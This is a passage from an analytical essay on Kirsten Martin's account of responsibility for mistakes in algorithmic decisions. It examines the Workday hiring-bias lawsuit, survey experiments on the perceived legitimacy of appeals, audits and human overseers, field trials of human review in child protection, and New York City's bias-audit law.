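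In 2016, by contrast, Facebook removed the employees who checked stories for Trending, its list of popular news topics, and left the choice to the algorithm. The employees had removed poorly sourced stories, and critics had accused the company of favouring liberal over conservative news. Martin objects that people had come to depend on Facebook for news, so the decision needed more human judgement.

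The critics complained about political slant, but the employees also kept out falsehoods. Facebook responded by removing the employees, and a *Washington Post* article that Martin cites reported that fake news had repeatedly trended since. She gives no figure for how often it had trended before, so her account doesn't establish how much difference the editors made. The case is also a problem for her threshold, which compares the size of the algorithm's role with the importance of the decision but leaves out how well people would do the work instead. Wanda Taylor could settle her doubt by looking at an ankle, but the Facebook editors made judgements that many people distrusted. Giving people a larger role brings in their mistakes, which someone has to govern too.

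### The 2021 advice on preventing errors and recovering from them

*Designing Ethical Technology Requires Systems for Anticipation and Resilience* (Martin and Parmar, 2021) gave managers a set of working practices. It appeared in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, in a series sponsored by the consulting firm Deloitte. Bidhan Parmar teaches at the Darden School, where Martin earned her doctorate.

Four of the practices help a company anticipate errors before release. The company should define success broadly, so that a team with a goal such as consistency also has limits such as fairness and transparency. It should keep a running log of mistakes AI has made. It should have some of its staff look for faults in their colleagues' work, because teams without much trust tend to keep quiet about risks. It should also test in stages, as drug companies do. One stage might measure how much an algorithm's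 training data differs from the data it will process in use, and the project would go ahead only if the difference was small enough.

The other five are meant for errors that get through anyway. Martin and Parmar advise companies to keep revising their software, offer appeals, prepare to explain decisions, and budget for repairing the damage. Companies should also protect employees who report errors, and reward outsiders who do so rather than threaten them with legal action. Finally, managers should consider the social history of a mistake, since an error does more harm to a group that already faces discrimination. Martin and Parmar call this "social embeddedness", although in 2019 Martin used the phrase for showing an output next to comparable decisions.

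This is more practical than the 2019 list of questions, because an outsider could check whether a company has an error log or a repair budget. There are still no pass marks, and two of the models conflict. A drug company must prove its product is safe before selling it, but Martin and Parmar also tell firms to treat their AI as a "perpetual beta", software that is never quite finished. That approach may be fine for music recommendations, but someone who loses a job because of unfinished software can't wait for the next version. For pivotal decisions, staged testing should come before continuing revision. A company that keeps revising must also record the version and data behind each decision, or it will have trouble hearing an appeal.

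Their case of Amazon's delivery drivers shows why a company might ignore this advice. Amazon designed a program to judge and fire contract drivers, who got no explanation and no appeals process they considered viable. Citing a Bloomberg article, Martin and Parmar write that managers found it cheaper to trust the algorithm than to pay people to investigate mistaken firings, as long as drivers were easy to replace. The mistakes persisted because the drivers bore most of the cost. Lack of access to another firm's code was not the cause, since Amazon was both developer and user. Advice to budget for repairs will do little for people in that position unless a court, a regulator or bad publicity makes such mistakes expensive for the firm.

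They also mention a medical algorithm that gave severely ill black patients a lower priority than they should have had. A test of overall accuracy could easily miss this, so the case supports checking errors by group. But they do not name the algorithm or explain what went wrong, and the remedy depends on the cause. More data might help if the developer had too little on black patients, but if the algorithm was predicting the wrong thing, such as the cost of a patient's care, more data would only improve that prediction.

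### A lawsuit over who answers for hiring software

Courts in the United States are considering how far a developer is responsible when other companies use its software to choose employees. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells such software, in 2023. He claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

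In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, meaning that it did part of their hiring for them. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for older applicants to pursue an age discrimination claim together. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that she again refused to dismiss discrimination claims in June 2026. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* explains that the California law claims survived because Workday is headquartered in that state. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

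The current dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) that they were asking to proceed as a class. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and also asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says it is a software vendor that made none of the decisions in question, and that its customers turn on and configure the features. It also says there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

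Martin's membership argument is that a firm that sells into a setting takes on its norms, which suggests that Workday has at least some responsibility. Her test would then divide that responsibility according to who could have found and corrected each mistake. An employer that can see the rejected applications and change the settings has a large share. But applicants who don't know whether software scored their applications can't identify a mistake, and only Workday and its customers can tell them whether it did.

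Two of Workday's arguments may be stronger legally than ethically. The company says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the two sides exchanged does not include it. This weakens the applicants' case, but it also means nobody can use the data to check whether the mistakes fall mostly on older people. Workday also says the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that did not. But most applications end that way everywhere, so a useful comparison would need the rejection rates for older and younger applicants at both sets of employers.

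### Publicised failures and missing comparisons

Almost all of these cases are failures that became public, and nobody has compared the firms involved with similar firms that followed Martin's advice. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 firms ignore the advice, and 1% of firms cause a scandal whether or not they follow it. Then 90 of the 100 scandals will come from firms that ignored the advice, and someone collecting newspaper stories could easily conclude that the advice works even though it made no difference.

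The cases help show how mistakes happen, but they provide little evidence of how often they happen or how much an appeals process would reduce them. A false match can cost someone a job, and a company can find it cheaper not to investigate. Successes are also much harder to find than failures, because journalists have nothing to report when an official catches a mistake in time. The details of what Wanda Taylor did are on record only because the applicant sued.

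## What surveys and field studies show about audits, appeals and human review

Surveys and field trials allow comparisons that the publicised cases don't, though on narrower questions. Researchers can use a survey to test whether people accept a decision more readily when a firm offers an appeal, or a field trial to test whether children suffer less harm when social workers can consult a risk score.

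### How people judge firms' decisions

Martin ran two survey projects with Ari Waldman, then at Northeastern University's law school. Both used factorial vignettes, which are short scenarios that a computer assembles from randomly chosen parts. A respondent might read that a program decides who gets a job at a grocery store, that it turned down an applicant based partly on the day of the week, and that the applicant can appeal to a review board. The respondent then moves a slider to show how much they agree or disagree with the statement "This decision is legitimate". The researchers record the answer on a scale from −100 to +100, which is hidden from the respondent. Because the parts vary independently, the researchers can estimate how many points each one adds or removes.

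In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) studied decisions by firms through nine surveys, each with 384 to 538 American respondents. Each respondent rated 20 to 30 scenarios. The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so their average ratings are a poor guide to what Americans in general think. The differences between scenarios within one survey are more reliable, because respondents saw randomly assigned scenarios.

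Respondents were warier of algorithms in important decisions. When a scenario described only the decision, hiring and insurance claims scored 47 points lower than advertisements and music playlists. This fits Martin's view that an algorithm's proper role may shrink as a decision becomes more important. But respondents rated human decisions almost as low as algorithmic ones. Human decisions averaged −17 in one survey, and algorithmic decisions with the same mix of outcomes and data averaged −21 in another.

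The results on race give the 2019 article its clearest support. Compared with basing a decision on online activity, basing it partly on race or ethnicity lowered ratings by 40 to 47 points, and using the day of the week lowered them by 23 to 35. Decisions with good outcomes had an average rating of 33, but the average was −34 if race had played a part, and offering an appeal raised that only to −25. Respondents therefore objected to the use of an improper factor even when the person affected had benefited, which Martin calls a process mistake.

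Bad outcomes also lowered ratings, by 44 points in the survey that added only outcomes. The gap between good and bad outcomes was about 60 points for advertisements and music but only 27 for hiring and insurance. When outcomes were bad, decisions about advertisements and music averaged −9, slightly worse than the −3 for a rejected job applicant or an unpaid insurance claim. Martin and Waldman suggest that people expect small decisions to be easy to get right. If so, the ratings partly measure surprise, and a manager who used them to decide where to spend money on oversight might put music recommendations ahead of hiring or insurance.

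The surveys also compared five safeguards. The table shows how many points four of them added or removed compared with the fifth, simply notifying people that a computer program had made the decision:

| Safeguard | Scenarios without an outcome | Scenarios with an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a review board | +4.5 | +8.3 |
| Yearly audit by an outside firm | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| A professional hired to oversee the decision | −6.5 | −0.4 (could be chance) |
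| Impact assessment by the firm | −6.6 | −4.6 |

These effects are small on a 200-point scale. In the two surveys where some decisions relied on race or the day of the week, none of the four safeguards made a statistically significant difference overall. The comparison is with notice, so the negative figures do not mean that an impact assessment is worse than no safeguard.

Offering an appeal raised approval most when the outcome was bad. Scenarios with bad outcomes had an average rating of −4 when they mentioned no safeguard and 18 when they offered an appeal, while ratings for good outcomes rose only from 33 to 36. Those averages come from separate surveys with different respondents, so the true effect of an appeal may be smaller. Still, the pattern supports Martin's emphasis on correcting mistakes. There is less support for her advice on finding mistakes early, because audits and impact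 assessments raised approval of a firm little or not at all.

### Government decisions and the human overseer

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, applied the same method to public policy. In their study, 294 people rated algorithmic decisions and 305 rated human ones, with 30 scenarios each. The decisions concerned which potholes to fix, how to fund schools, where to send police patrols, which health services patients receive and whom to release on parole. The scenarios also varied the source of the data and the share of decisions that were wrong, from 10% to 50%.

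Each extra ten percentage points of error lowered ratings by 11 points for an algorithm and 15 for a human decision-maker. Compared with giving notice, having no safeguard lowered an algorithm's rating by 23 points, while hiring a professional to oversee it raised the rating by 11. An overseer helped more in important decisions, the opposite of what Waldman and Martin had expected. The gain was 19 points for parole and 2 for potholes, and the 2-point gain could be due to chance.

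People valued a human overseer in government but not in firms, although the two projects described the overseer in almost the same words. People may expect different things of governments and companies. The government scenarios also always stated an error rate, which gave an overseer an obvious job, while the firm scenarios included appeals and audits, which may have made an overseer look weak by comparison. Neither project tested these explanations. In line with the result for firms, *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) warns that human oversight alone may not make a system seem fairer.

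In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a survey experiment by the research organisation RAND, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) found that people judged algorithms more harshly than humans for identical decisions about employment and unemployment. This is compatible with the government survey's finding that each additional mistake lowered a human's rating more than an algorithm's. People in that survey started out more critical of algorithms, rating those without any safeguard −26 on average, compared with −9 for human decisions.

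In the government survey, the scenarios set the error rate independently of the safeguard, so a program with a professional overseer made as many mistakes as one without. Yet adding the overseer raised approval about as much as cutting the error rate by ten percentage points, or by about 17 points for parole. An agency could apparently gain the same approval even if the overseer corrected nothing. Respondents may have assumed that the overseer would correct mistakes, but they were not told this.

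### Approval and the right to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), two philosophers of technology, question this whole line of research in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*. They distinguish descriptive legitimacy, the public's belief that someone is entitled to make a decision, from normative legitimacy, which requires that they actually are entitled to make it. The public can be wrong, as it was about Volkswagen and Enron, which had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that beliefs about algorithms are especially likely to be wrong because firms keep the systems secret, the results look objective, and people stop questioning what they use every day. They quote the opening question of the government study as an example of the descriptive approach, and complain that it is often unclear whether writers in this field are setting normative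 legitimacy aside or confusing it with descriptive legitimacy.

Martin and Waldman understand this. In the firm study, they expressly decline to defend algorithmic decisions or to suggest that any safeguard makes them legitimate in a democracy. In the government study, they warn against treating popular approval as the only consideration. But the objection does apply to some of their policy advice. They urge lawmakers to consider limits on data and uses rather than procedural safeguards, partly because most procedures earned so little approval. An impact assessment could prevent a good deal of harm even if it didn't improve outsiders' opinion of the firm.

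Part of the best reply comes from Stone and Mittelstadt themselves, who point out that organisations need public support to keep operating, so disapproval can force them to change, as campaigns against sweatshops put pressure on Nike and Apple. Another part comes from Martin's own theory, in which process mistakes depend on the norms of the setting. Asking people which factors they consider improper is a reasonable way to learn those norms, though it doesn't show that the norms are just.

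Their deeper point, which is harder to answer, is that legitimacy depends on who should have power, and appeals, audits and accuracy only concern how it is used. You might manage a friend's money better than your friend does, and explain every choice, without being entitled to manage it. Similarly, a firm could find, judge and correct all its mistakes and still not be entitled to make the decision.

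This matters little for an employer choosing staff, because Stone and Mittelstadt accept that existing law may already have legitimised the employer's power to do so. It matters more for outside developers such as the maker of COMPAS, which gained influence over who stays in jail before trial. Martin's membership argument covers what such a developer owes the court, but not who authorised its influence.

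### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Experiments and field studies from before 2025 found mixed results. In 2019 Green and Chen gave participants a pretrial case file, sometimes with an algorithm's risk score, and asked them to decide. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened their racial disparity, because participants anchored on the number. The same work warns that people who must approve every decision start to rubber-stamp them as the volume grows.

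*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found better results among the staff of a child-maltreatment hotline, who used a scoring tool to help decide which reports to follow up. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when it displayed a wrong score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the tool had miscalculated information about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, but staff could look up the correct records, so, like Wanda Taylor, they had something to check the computer's answer against.

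The strongest evidence comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a more recent randomised trial in child protection in one American county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult an algorithm that scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of entering foster care within two years. Using the tool was voluntary and the teams kept full control of the decision. They used it in at least 73% of cases.

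Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the tool saved them from searching for a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. The gains were largest in complicated cases. The teams also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, without a detectable increase in harm. This result is tentative because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

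The trial randomised access to the algorithm, so it shows directly that an algorithm can improve human decisions. For legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills could not let the algorithm decide alone, so they had to estimate whether the humans improved on it. They estimated that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone, in both child safety and fairness, but this finding depends on more assumptions than the trial result does. The workers also made the decisions themselves, with the score as one piece of information, so the findings may not apply to someone who gets two minutes to approve a finished decision.

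A simple calculation shows why the same reviewer can help in one place and do harm in another. Let e be the share of the algorithm's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if:

c × e > w × (1 − e)

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an algorithm's wrong decisions and overturns 5% of the right ones. If the algorithm is wrong 10% of the time, then in 1,000 decisions the reviewer removes 50 mistakes and adds 45, a net reduction of five. If the algorithm is wrong only 5% of the time, the reviewer removes 25 mistakes and adds about 48, so review increases the total. An organisation that counts only successful corrections would think review was working in both cases. Survey respondents, who learn only that an overseer exists, cannot tell the two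 cases apart either.

A human with the power to overrule can therefore improve decisions if they have independent information and enough time to use it. Formal authority alone may make a decision more acceptable to the public without improving it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that focusing on the reviewer can draw attention away from the person being judged, who also needs a chance to understand and question the decision. An appeal offers some of that chance, and the person appealing often knows facts that are missing from the file. But the trial and the hotline study tested staff who use scores, and neither tested appeals. The safeguard that did best in the firm surveys still needs a field test of how many mistakes it corrects.

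### New York City's audit rule

New York City has tried audits on a large scale. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless the tools have had a bias audit in the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

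The auditor, who must be independent, calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. American employment lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city sets no minimum ratio.

Such an audit can miss serious mistakes. In the invented hiring example earlier, the algorithm passed 30% of group A and 25% of group B, giving an impact ratio of 0.83. That is above the usual warning level, even though suitable applicants from group B were three times as likely to be rejected as those from group A. The audit also doesn't have to cover age, the basis of the group claim in *Mobley v. Workday*.

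For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had published an audit.

A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The published audits were suspiciously favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid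 for an audit and then kept it private.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the state auditors called the city's hotline with test questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

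Both the surveys and the New York evidence show that announcing an audit achieves little by itself. But New York's audit rule is weak, because employers decide whether it covers them and can publish a poor result without having to fix anything. The published reports also don't show whether discrimination has fallen. The rule puts its duties on employers, but most of them rent their tools, and *Null Compliance* points out that neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the developer's training data. By Martin's test, the developer should be responsible for mistakes that only it can find.

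The EU's AI Act divides the duties in a way closer to her argument. For high-risk systems, which include hiring software, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it. The organisation using it must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements cover most of what a reviewer needs, but a firm could appoint well-trained overseers and still not know how many mistakes they correct or add.
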